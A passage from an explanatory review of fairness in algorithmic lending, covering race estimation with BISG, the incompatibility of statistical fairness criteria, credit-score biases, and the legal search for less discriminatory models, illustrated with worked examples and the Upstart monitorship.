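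Better information narrows the range. In Chen and colleagues' example it shrinks to a single value, because everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision. Kallus and colleagues tested 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with county and income as the only clues to race. Every range contained the true gap, but all the ranges were wide and included zero. Surnames would have helped, so a full BISG audit may be more informative. The test still shows how much a precise-looking estimate can depend on the auditor's assumptions.

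### What regulators say about BISG

The CFPB did much to make BISG the standard method. It used BISG in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement, and in similar cases over the next three years. In 2014 it published a paper explaining its methodology. Black and colleagues found that many companies took this as tacit permission to test for discrimination without asking customers about race. The Ally case also provoked a long dispute over whether these estimates were reliable enough to support such large penalties.

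Federal examiners have used proxies to look for disparate treatment as well as disparate impact. According to Fisher and colleagues, the examiners' 2021 procedures list estimated racial gaps in approvals as a possible sign of disparate treatment when a lender has no HMDA data. BISG could therefore remain relevant under ECOA even if courts accept the CFPB's view that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. An estimated gap would not prove intent, but it could help an examiner choose which loan files to read.

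The CFPB has since become much less willing to act on such evidence. Black and colleagues report that shortly before the executive order of April 2025, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". This policy does not depend on the errors in BISG, since it would also exclude a case built only on accurate, self-reported race data. In its 2026 rule, the CFPB declined to confirm that lenders may estimate race for their own tests.

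By contrast, Xin and colleagues report that some insurance regulators anticipate that insurers will infer race by accepted statistical methods when they lack direct data. They cite a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter from New York's insurance regulator, and advise these regulators not to treat estimated race as a simple substitute for actual race.

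## Statistical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

The adverse impact ratio measures a gap between groups, but calling the gap unfair requires a standard for what should be equal. Statisticians have proposed several standards, which differ mainly in whom they compare: all applicants, those who would repay, or those the lender approved. When two groups repay at different rates, a lender generally cannot meet all of these standards at once.

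### Five criteria

Let D be 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. G is the applicant's group and S is the predicted risk of default.

- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group, so P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). This is the same as an adverse impact ratio of 1.
- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, so P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
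- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and the lender also approves the same share of each group's defaulters, so P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).
- Equal predictive value: approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group, so P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).
- Calibration within groups: people with the same predicted risk default at that rate in each group, so P(Y = 0 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and group g.

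In the running example, 885 people in group A and 805 in group B would repay. The lender approves 825 of them in A and 625 in B, along with 75 people from each group who would default.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 90.0% | 70.0% | Demographic parity |
| Repayers approved | 93.2% | 77.6% | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
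| Defaulters approved | 65.2% | 38.5% | Equalised odds |
| Approved applicants who repay | 91.7% | 89.3% | Equal predictive value |

The lender fails all four of these criteria, although its score is calibrated in both groups. Predictive value differs between the groups despite calibration because more of B's approved applicants come from the middle band.

A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid. Atif and Giudici note that this strongly affects which criteria are meaningful in credit scoring. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) offers a statistical test that works with any of the criteria based on approvals, errors or predictive value, but the test cannot supply the missing outcomes. For those, some researchers use credit bureau files, which show whether people paid their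 other debts.

### Deriving the conflict

Let p be the share of a group who would repay, T the share of those repayers whom the lender approves, F the share of defaulters it approves, and V the share of approved applicants who repay. From a group of N people, the lender approves pTN repayers and (1 − p)FN defaulters. The ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is therefore (1 − p)F / pT. By the definition of V, the same ratio is (1 − V) / V. Setting the two equal and solving for F gives:

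F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

For A, this is (0.885/0.115) × (75/825) × 0.9322 = 0.652. For B, it is (0.805/0.195) × (75/625) × 0.7764 = 0.385. Both results match the table.

If V and T were the same in both groups, only the first factor would differ, the odds of repayment, which are 7.7 in A and 4.1 in B. A model with V at 90% and T at 80% in both groups would have to approve 68% of A's defaulters and 37% of B's. No choice of inputs or algorithm avoids this, because the equation follows from counting people. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a lender that approves no defaulters in either group or approves nobody.

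*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

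In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem that applies to scores without a cutoff. The theorem has three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for repayers in each group, and the same average score for defaulters in each group. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

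The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let d be a group's default rate, u the average predicted risk of its repayers and v that of its defaulters. In a calibrated model, the average prediction for the whole group equals d, so:

d = (1 − d)u + dv

Unless prediction is perfect (u = 0 and v = 1), only one value of d solves this equation for any given u and v, so two groups with the same u and v must have the same default rate. In the running example, repayers have an average predicted risk of 10.3% in A and 17.0% in B, and defaulters have 21.1% and 29.6%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem applies to human judgement as well.

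Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict. A group's approval rate is pT + (1 − p)F, where p is the share of applicants who would repay, T is the approval rate for repayers and F is the approval rate for defaulters. Equalised odds requires T and F to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, their approval rates can then match only if T equals F, which means the model is no better than random selection at telling repayers from defaulters. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches this conclusion and suggests addressing the causes of unequal base rates in society. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues (2023) with showing that every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration is incompatible.

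These results still allow a calibrated score to produce yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates in both groups. If the lender in the example approved everyone, T and F would be 100% in both groups and the score would still be calibrated, though predictive value would differ. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) presents an algorithm that searches for the most accurate calibrated score with the smallest possible gap in error rates. On COMPAS data, it could eliminate the gap. In a lending application, it raised both profit and the chance that creditworthy people got loans, compared with a model that only left out sensitive traits. By the equation above, if the two groups' base rates differ, their approved applicants will still repay at different rates under any such score.

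### Two opposite biases in the same scores

American credit scores show the conflict on a large scale. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among people with a VantageScore (a widely used credit score) of 650, 61% of black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, compared with 52% of Hispanic, 47% of white and 39% of Asian people. Judged by calibration, the score understates the risk of black borrowers relative to other groups. The Federal Reserve Board had found the same with data from 2003.

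The same score is too harsh on black consumers when judged by how it treats people who always pay. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that among 25-year-olds with spotless past and future repayment records, black consumers scored more than 30 points lower than white consumers.

Correcting the first bias would make the second worse. Bakker and colleagues estimate that using race as a predictor would widen the average gap between the scores of black and white consumers from 100 points to about 130. That would lower the scores of many black consumers who never miss a payment.

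The company behind VantageScore published a study that estimated race from postcodes and found no racial miscalibration. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result with the same method and concluded that estimating race from postcodes was the main reason the bias did not appear.

### The 2016 credit-score case study

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and compared them with other fairness rules using credit scores from the Federal Reserve Board's 2003 sample. They counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on any account as a defaulter. Their hypothetical lender made money on any group of borrowers in which fewer than 18% defaulted. For each rule, they found the score cutoffs that earned the lender the most.

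| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each race | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, a single cutoff for everyone made black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity made them more likely to qualify. Equalised odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for minorities, and the rule prevented the lender from using that added accuracy. Equalised odds also required two cutoffs for each race, with a lottery for applicants who fell between them.

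The study became a standard illustration, but its percentages are a poor guide to what a lender would lose. It measured default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues put the new-loan rate at about 2% for borrowers at the cutoff, but used the broader measure because it showed the differences between the rules more clearly.

### Equal error rates or equal treatment of equal risks

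Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that lenders should not aim for equal error rates. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, the same inframarginality problem that distorts comparisons of default rates. In the running example, the groups' error rates differ even though people with the same risk always get the same decision.

To equalise these rates, the lender would have to treat equally risky people differently. Using the existing bands, the most profitable way to satisfy equalised odds is to approve everyone at low risk, nobody at high risk, and a random 15% of group A's middle band and 79% of group B's. The lender would then approve about 69% of repayers and 32% of defaulters in both groups. Approvals would fall from 900 to 645 in A and from 700 to 616 in B, the group the rule was supposed to help.

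Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) report that most formal definitions of fairness, including those that limit the influence of protected traits, tend to produce policies when another available policy would do better on every goal.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that lenders should estimate risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if they help, and apply one cutoff to everyone. They accept that this is not always best, such as when a society wants different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-term distribution of wealth. A single cutoff also works well only if the score is good, and calibration does not ensure that. A lender that assigned a risk of 11.5% to everyone in A and 19.5% to everyone in B would be perfectly calibrated within both groups, but it would refuse everyone in B, including 300 people whose actual risk is 5%. Corbett-Davies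 and Goel describe a similar example based on redlining, in which a bank scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history.

Equal opportunity is a useful warning sign here, because the crude lender approves every repayer in A and none in B. Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring it would give lenders better incentives. A lender that profits from a single cutoff may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, whose creditworthy members then go without loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender's poor predictions reduce its own profit, so it has a reason to collect better data. This argument is good when better data exist, but if the remaining difference is in actual risk, more data won't remove it, and the lender may find it cheapest to refuse more of the better-off group. In the example, it could satisfy equal opportunity by turning away 162 people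 in A's middle band without approving anyone else from B.

### Refused repayers and approved defaulters

The lender in the running example refuses 60 people in group A who would have repaid, and 180 in group B. It also approves 75 people in each group who will default. A refused repayer loses the chance to buy a car or start a business. An approved defaulter gets the money but ends up with debts, fees and a damaged credit record. So it is unclear whether group A benefits from having a larger share of its defaulters approved (65.2%, against 38.5% in group B).

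*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) uses this asymmetry to argue for equalised odds. Demographic parity can push a lender to approve people who will default, which may leave a disadvantaged group worse off. Equal predictive value can hold even when creditworthy members of one group are much less likely to be approved. Equalised odds tracks both kinds of error separately. These are sound objections to the alternatives, but they don't establish that both error rates should be equal across groups. If default and refusal do different amounts of harm, a policy should weight the two errors accordingly, which equalised odds does not do.

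Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model these consequences directly. In their model, a borrower who repays with probability ρ can expect a change in credit score of:

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Here c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for default. Suppose c₊ is +10 points and c₋ is −30. The example lender's ordinary policy would raise B's average score by 4 points. To reach demographic parity at 90%, the lender would also have to approve 200 people from B's high-risk band, who would lose an average of 6 points each. B's average gain would fall to 2.8 points.

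Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the values used in the model. Under a mild assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers the average, because it avoids borrowers who are likely to default. A fairness rule is less likely to do harm when the lender has been underestimating the group's ability to repay. The model leaves out any direct harm from being refused a loan, which makes cautious lending look better, though they explain how to add it.

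### Whether repayment is a fair yardstick

Every criterion except demographic parity relies on repayment data. If those data are biased, a model can meet these criteria and still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss label bias, which arises when the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. Their main example is arrests, since police may arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence.

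Missed payments depend less on an official's discretion than arrests do, but lenders can still influence them. A higher interest rate may cause a borrower to default, and Duarte and Fonseca found that a low score can itself cause some borrowers to default. If a lender had overcharged group B for years, its records would show that B was risky, and a model calibrated to those records would appear to justify the prices.

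Bakker and colleagues provide some evidence that unequal loan terms are not the main cause of the racial gaps they found. The most common delinquencies among young adults were unpaid phone, television and energy bills, whose terms are much the same for everyone. The gaps also appeared before most people had taken on large debts.

Accurate credit records can still reflect earlier disadvantages. Bakker and colleagues attribute at least half of the differences in delinquency between people from different hometowns to where they spent their childhood, which nobody chooses. Whether a lender should ignore such differences is a moral and political question. Demographic parity makes lenders bear the cost of these differences by making loans they would otherwise refuse, whereas a single cutoff leaves that cost with the applicants.

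### How the criteria relate to the law

Demographic parity most closely matches the first step of a disparate-impact case, but the law does not require equal approval rates, because a lender can justify a difference. Calibration and a single cutoff are more relevant to that justification. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single, well-chosen cutoff on accurate risk estimates rules out unjustified disparate impact. Their argument depends on the estimates being as good as they can be. A plaintiff may still win at the third step by finding a less discriminatory alternative.

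Equal opportunity resembles the aim Congress declared in ECOA, that credit should be equally available to all creditworthy customers, but how closely depends on what "creditworthy" means. If it means people who would repay, the lender in the running example falls short, since it approves 93.2% of them in group A and 77.6% in group B. If it means people whose risk is acceptable when they apply, the lender approves all of them in both groups. The second reading is more practical because no lender can know in advance who will repay.

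Auditing a model against a fairness criterion is also legally different from enforcing the criterion. Hardt and colleagues enforced their criterion with a separate cutoff for each race, which would be disparate treatment under ECOA. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) observes that researchers have paid little attention to turning doctrines such as disparate impact into measurable criteria.

The reason a score is related to an outcome also matters legally, but none of the five criteria can detect it. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two cases. In one, the most accurate score combines financial activity with a characteristic that merely reveals group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment. Most people would object more to the first score, but the joint statistics of score, group and repayment are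 identical in the two cases, so any test based only on them must produce the same result for both. To distinguish a discount-chain variable from a measure of wealth, a court would have to examine the inputs and their causes.

### Individual, counterfactual and effort-based fairness

Other definitions start from individual applicants. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a lender to treat similar people similarly. The lender therefore needs a measure of how similar any two applicants are for lending purposes, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a suitable one can be hard to find. If similarity means predicted risk, the result is close to the single cutoff.

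Counterfactual fairness, proposed by Kusner and colleagues (2017), requires that an applicant would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* notes that a prediction fails this test if any variable it uses is affected by the protected trait. If sex or race affects wages, for example, a model that uses income would fail, as would most credit models.

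*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, July 2026) proposes a fairness criterion that compares how much refused applicants would have to change to get approved. If one refused applicant needs another $200 of income and an otherwise comparable one needs $400, the second needs to make more effort. An applicant's effort is the smallest total change that would reach the approval cutoff, with each kind of change weighted by its difficulty. Only feasible changes count, so fixed traits such as age are excluded. The criterion, called effort parity, is met when the average effort of refused applicants is the same in each group.

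For logistic regression, and with a separate cost for each input, the formula is:

effort = (z* − z) / √(Σ bⱼ²/wⱼ)

Here z is the applicant's weighted sum of inputs in a model that predicts repayment, z* is the sum needed for approval, bⱼ is the model's weight on input j, and wⱼ is the effort of changing that input. A second version accounts for changes in one input that also change another. If higher income also lowers an applicant's debt ratio, this version counts only the effort of raising the income.

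On mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that refused women needed more effort than refused men to gain approval, even when the model met standard fairness criteria. Adding a penalty for this gap during training cut it by more than half and changed the predictions modestly. The second version cut the gap by more than 90% but had a larger effect on accuracy and returns.

The formula's denominator is the same for everyone, so for logistic regression the effort gap only compares how far below the cutoff each group's refused applicants are on average. This is a weakness because that average, like a default rate among approved borrowers, depends on how risk is spread within the group. In the running example, all refused applicants have a predicted risk of 40%, so both groups would need the same effort under a logistic model, although the lender refuses B three times as often as A. The result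 also depends on cost weights that someone has to choose.

Fang and colleagues accept that an effort gap does not prove unfair treatment, and recommend measuring it alongside other checks. They suggest that applicants could challenge such a gap under the effects test in Regulation B. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed that test, so a challenge would now be easier to bring under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

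## Business justification and the search for less discriminatory models

Disparate-impact claims against lenders now arise mainly over home loans or under state law. A lender facing one does not have to meet any of these fairness criteria. It can justify a gap by showing that its model serves a legitimate business need, unless another model would serve that need with less disparity. Most of the dispute is about how hard a lender must look for that other model and how much accuracy it must give up to use it.

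### Which reasons courts accept

Coots and colleagues report that creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as justifying a disparity in lending. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), for example, a federal court in Illinois said that a lender must show that its policy has "a manifest relationship to the creditworthiness of the applicant".

Courts have rejected "market forces" as a business justification. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to accept a lender's argument that competition explained why black and white borrowers got different terms. Suppose two applicants each have a 5% risk of default, but one lives in a town with a single bank and will accept a higher rate. A model that predicts who will accept a higher rate may be accurate and very profitable, but under this reasoning it could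 not justify a racial gap in prices. Coots and colleagues expect the same principle to cover pricing by algorithm, though nobody had litigated the point when they wrote.

Predicting default is much easier to defend, but accuracy alone may not be enough. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax spent three years as independent monitor of the online lending platform Upstart. According to its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a variable usually counts as serving a business need if it predicts a relevant outcome and does not do so merely as a proxy for a protected group. The discount-chain variable would fail this test, since it predicts default only because more of the chain's shoppers belong to group B.

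Which outcomes are relevant is also unsettled. Upstart's model predicts early repayment as well as default, because both affect the cash a loan brings in. The monitor thought a court would probably accept both aims, but noted that some people argue for a narrower view. On a strict reading of the creditworthiness cases, early repayment is a doubtful justification for a racial gap, since someone who repays early is a good credit risk.

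### How good an alternative has to be

A less discriminatory alternative (LDA) has to serve the lender's purpose about as well as the current model, but regulators have never settled how close its performance must be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) collects their different standards. HUD refused to require that an alternative in housing be "equally effective". The Federal Housing Finance Agency suggested that comparable performance was enough, and that lenders might have to bear minimal costs. Joint procedures for bank examiners have used both "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective".

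HUD has changed its position on the cost of less discriminatory alternatives. In 2020 it said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*).

The CFPB has sometimes expected lenders to give up revenue. It brought cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota over policies that let car dealers mark up borrowers' interest rates. In each case it named three alternatives, all of which would have reduced the lender's interest income. These were enforcement actions, so they don't show what a court would have required. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that courts rarely reach the question of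 alternatives in lending cases, and that regulators' cases usually settle first.

The easiest case is an alternative that costs the lender nothing. Suppose the lender in the running example can also see applicants' bank accounts. A cash-flow variable, such as how often the balance runs low, identifies 20 people in A's high-risk band and 100 in B's whose default risk is only 12%. These loans earn an average of 2.8 each, so the lender approves them.

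| | Current model | With the cash-flow variable |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 900 | 920 |
| Approved in B | 700 | 800 |
| AIR | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Profit | 7,000 | 7,336 |

The other 280 people in the high-risk band now have an average estimated risk of 52% instead of 40%, but the lender was already refusing them. A plaintiff who proposed this model would have a strong case under any of the regulators' formulas, unless the bank data cost more than the extra 336 in profit.

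### Why equally accurate models can differ

A lender may be able to narrow a gap between groups even without new data, because two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. The current model refuses 240 people who would have repaid, 60 in A and 180 in B. Another model might also refuse 240 repayers, but 120 from each group, and otherwise make the same decisions. With that model, the lender would approve 840 people in A and 760 in B, earn the same 7,000 and raise the AIR to 0.90. Although accuracy would be unchanged, the lender would turn away 60 more creditworthy people in A.

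Training a model involves random choices, such as which records go into the training sample and in what order the software processes them. Repeating the process with a different random seed can produce a model that is just as accurate but approves different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Depending on the data, one of these models may have a much smaller gap between groups, but a lender has to train them to find out.

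### Search methods

Most lenders' searches start with the variables. The simplest method, drop-one analysis, has three steps:

1. Train the model and record its performance and its disparity.
2. Remove one variable, retrain and record both figures again. Put the variable back and repeat this for every other variable.
3. Among the versions whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the original, pick the one with the smallest disparity.

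Suppose the lender in the running example tries this before it has any cash-flow data and gets these invented results:

| Version | Approved in A | Approved in B | AIR | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 900 | 700 | 0.78 | 7,000 |
| Without length of credit history | 890 | 712 | 0.80 | 6,950 |
| Without past late payments | 850 | 748 | 0.88 | 5,600 |

Dropping length of credit history from the model reduces profit by 0.7%. A lender willing to lose up to 1% of profit would make the change, but one that accepts no loss would keep the current model. Dropping late payments narrows the gap far more but reduces profit by a fifth, which hardly any lender would accept.

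A lender can also replace a variable with a better measure of the same thing. Gillis and colleagues give the example of gross income, which can disadvantage elderly applicants because it ignores differences in tax. A measure that counts untaxed income at its full value still reflects ability to repay and assesses older applicants more accurately.

Testing variables by removing them one at a time works badly on large models. When inputs overlap, the remaining ones supply most of the information that the removed one did, so the model changes little. The useful change may also involve several variables at once, and a model with 300 inputs has 44,850 possible pairs.

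Lenders with more computing power therefore train hundreds or thousands of candidates. They vary the inputs, the random seed and the training software's settings, discard every candidate outside the tolerance, and choose the one with the smallest gap. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) call tuning one type of model a "vertical" search. They also recommend a "horizontal" search, which compares different types, such as logistic regression and tree-based models, and plots each one's benefit to financial inclusion against its harm to minority borrowers. A horizontal search is cheap enough for a small lender. Their demonstration uses HMDA mortgage data from 2021, which record lenders' decisions but not defaults, so it cannot show which type of model best predicts repayment.

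Industry critics objected that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since the next candidate might always be better. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. The lender may stop when the expected reduction in disparity from training one more model is no greater than c/b, where c is the cost of training that model and b is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If a model costs $500 to train and the lender values each percentage-point reduction at $50,000, it can stop once the expected reduction is 0.01 percentage points or less.

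The method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on the expected improvement, and this limit holds with high probability. The lender could show the result to a court as evidence that it had searched long enough. In tests on public credit and housing data, the gain per additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a model that uses other data, such as the cash-flow variable, could still be better.

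### Computing the best alternative

Random retraining can miss a good model. Gillis and colleagues instead treat the search as a mathematical problem with an exact answer. Write FNR for the share of repayers a model refuses and FPR for the share of defaulters it approves. The computer looks for the model f that solves:

minimise disparity(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's error rates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the increases the lender will tolerate, normally zero. The method covers linear models, which approve anyone whose weighted sum of inputs is high enough. As it runs, the software tracks the best model found so far and a lower limit on the disparity any linear model could achieve. If the best model's disparity equals that limit, no better linear model exists for those data. The method can therefore help a plaintiff by producing an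 alternative, or help a lender by showing that there isn't one.

Limiting both error rates prevents an alternative model from reducing one kind of mistake by making more of the other, but it can be stricter than the business requires. With no tolerance for an increase in either rate, the cash-flow model in the running example would fail, even though it earns the lender more and shrinks the gap. It refuses 8% of repayers, compared with 14% under the current model, but about 14 of the 120 new borrowers will default, which raises the share of defaulters approved from 48% to 53%.

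Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, covering three public data sets, two types of baseline model and three scenarios, and found an alternative with a smaller gap in every one. The most striking result used data released by the scoring company FICO. Under the baseline model, the refusal rate for creditworthy people was 13.9 percentage points higher for those with thin credit files than for those with thick ones. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points, with fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful approvals overall. Thin-file applicants are not a protected group, though auditors sometimes use them as a stand-in for one.

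These gains are somewhat overstated because the method fitted each alternative to the same records it then used for the comparison, while the baseline was trained on other records. On fresh data, the improvement held in 15 of the 18 cases. In the smallest data set, with 1,000 people, several alternatives refused none of the borrowers in the audit sample who repaid, probably because they were overfitted to a few hundred records.

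### Why numbers alone cannot define an alternative

Overfitting is a general problem for the legal test. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives a deliberately absurd example. After a lender has used its model for a year, a plaintiff has records of old loans with known outcomes and of new applicants with known race. The plaintiff proposes a rule that approves every old borrower who repaid and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless because it is only a memorised list of people.

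No clear line separates this rule from an ordinary complex model that has overfit its training data. Developers usually test for overfitting on data they have held back, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA by its projected performance. A court would have to find it reasonable to expect that the alternative will be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. The court might trust a simple alternative more than a complicated one that scored slightly better on past data.

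The definition also depends on the purpose of the case. Suppose two models looked identical during development and the lender picked one, but data from later applicants show that the other would have had a smaller gap. To decide whether the lender did something wrong, the court should consider what the lender could have known when it chose. But if the aim is to fix future decisions, the court should use all the data and order the lender to switch models. Laufer and colleagues leave this conflict unresolved. One option would be to order the switch without awarding damages for the past.

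They give less support to the argument that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. With perfect foresight, the lender in the running example would approve exactly the 885 people in A and the 805 in B who will repay, and earn 16,900. Refusing 80 of A's repayers would equalise the approval rates and reduce earnings to 16,100. So for any model that earns less than 16,100, some set of decisions earns at least as much with no gap. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold, and real models fall far short of it.

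A lender therefore can't claim that a less discriminatory alternative is mathematically impossible, but the theorem doesn't help a plaintiff much either. The decisions it refers to depend on knowing who will repay, and there may be no model that can produce them from the data available when people apply.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked, so the difficulty does little to justify not searching. They tested the simple approach on census income data by training up to 100 models on random samples and choosing the one with the smallest gap. On average, the gap on fresh data shrank as the number of models grew, with no loss of performance. However, the chosen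 model was often not the best of the batch, because its advantage was partly due to chance.

A court might want to know whether an apparent alternative could be due to chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test that starts by assuming no alternative exists and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of these counts. Under this definition, a lender would not have to adopt a model that helped one group by making worse predictions about another.

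### How lenders search in practice

The interviews by Black and colleagues give the first detailed account of what lenders do. Staff typically begin by rating each model's risk, and they give the closest review to models that decide who gets a loan. Some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists by how clearly they relate to credit and how closely they track a protected trait. If a model shows a significant disparity, the fair lending team looks for an alternative, most often by drop-one analysis. A former regulator said few companies went further. Several interviewees considered the method obsolete for complex models, and a few described searching thousands of candidate models within a tolerance of 1–2%.

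Other lenders accepted no loss in predictive performance. One interviewee recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another described modellers whose baseline scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separated repayers from defaulters, and who would not consider an alternative that scored 0.49. Yet some of the same institutions let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they rebuilt it. A loss too small to justify rebuilding a model seems too small to rule out a fairer one. Some lenders are less strict, according to *Algorithmic UDAP*, and accept any alternative that still outperforms an earlier version of their own model.

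Business executives usually make the final decision. They may reject an alternative as too expensive and accept the legal risk, and the fair lending team then writes a memo to justify the gap to regulators. One bank often skipped statistical testing when a model used only ordinary credit data, because its staff were confident they could defend the model.

Restricting what modellers can see slows the search for less discriminatory models. Many lenders do not let modellers see applicants' estimated race, or even the results of disparity tests, in case they use the information and commit disparate treatment. One engineer said that modellers would learn only that they had to change the model, without being told how. One institution gave its modellers an automatic tool for estimating bias but limited how often they could run it, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could work out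 a good deal about race from the results.

As a compromise, some lenders train models with different inputs and settings and use demographic data only to choose among the finished models. Their lawyers were comfortable with this because the training never uses race. Black and colleagues think lenders are generally too cautious about using demographic data, but the CFPB's recent warnings about racial balancing give lenders some reason for caution.

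A search also has to cover many groups at once. One engineer described a grid of two sexes by seven racial categories, where improving results for one group could easily worsen them for another.

Lenders ran these searches mainly because of examinations, so many may search less now that federal examiners have stopped looking for disparate impact. One interviewee, who worried more about an unpleasant examination than about lawsuits, said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Black and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and spoke to nobody at a smaller lender, so the typical search programme may be weaker than the ones they heard about.

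### The dispute at Upstart

Upstart's platform uses machine learning and unusual data, including where applicants studied, to approve and price loans for its partner banks. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than similar applicants who studied elsewhere. Upstart disputed the finding, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model and publish the results.

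Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for colleges of this kind, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

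The monitor did not find any single variable likely to be acting as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though its method could not detect proxies that the model formed by combining variables. In Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), which announced the final report, the parties said that there were no pricing disparities. The monitor did find some differences in price, but all were below its threshold for practical significance. For approvals, the AIR for black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for starting a search for less discriminatory models, which is stricter than the four-fifths benchmark.

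The monitor then varied the model's settings and combinations of variables, and found an alternative that would have narrowed the gap. Besides meeting the accuracy condition, an alternative had to pass ordinary checks on model quality, and it could not create a significant disparity for another group or significantly worsen an existing one. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended the method for future versions instead of that alternative.

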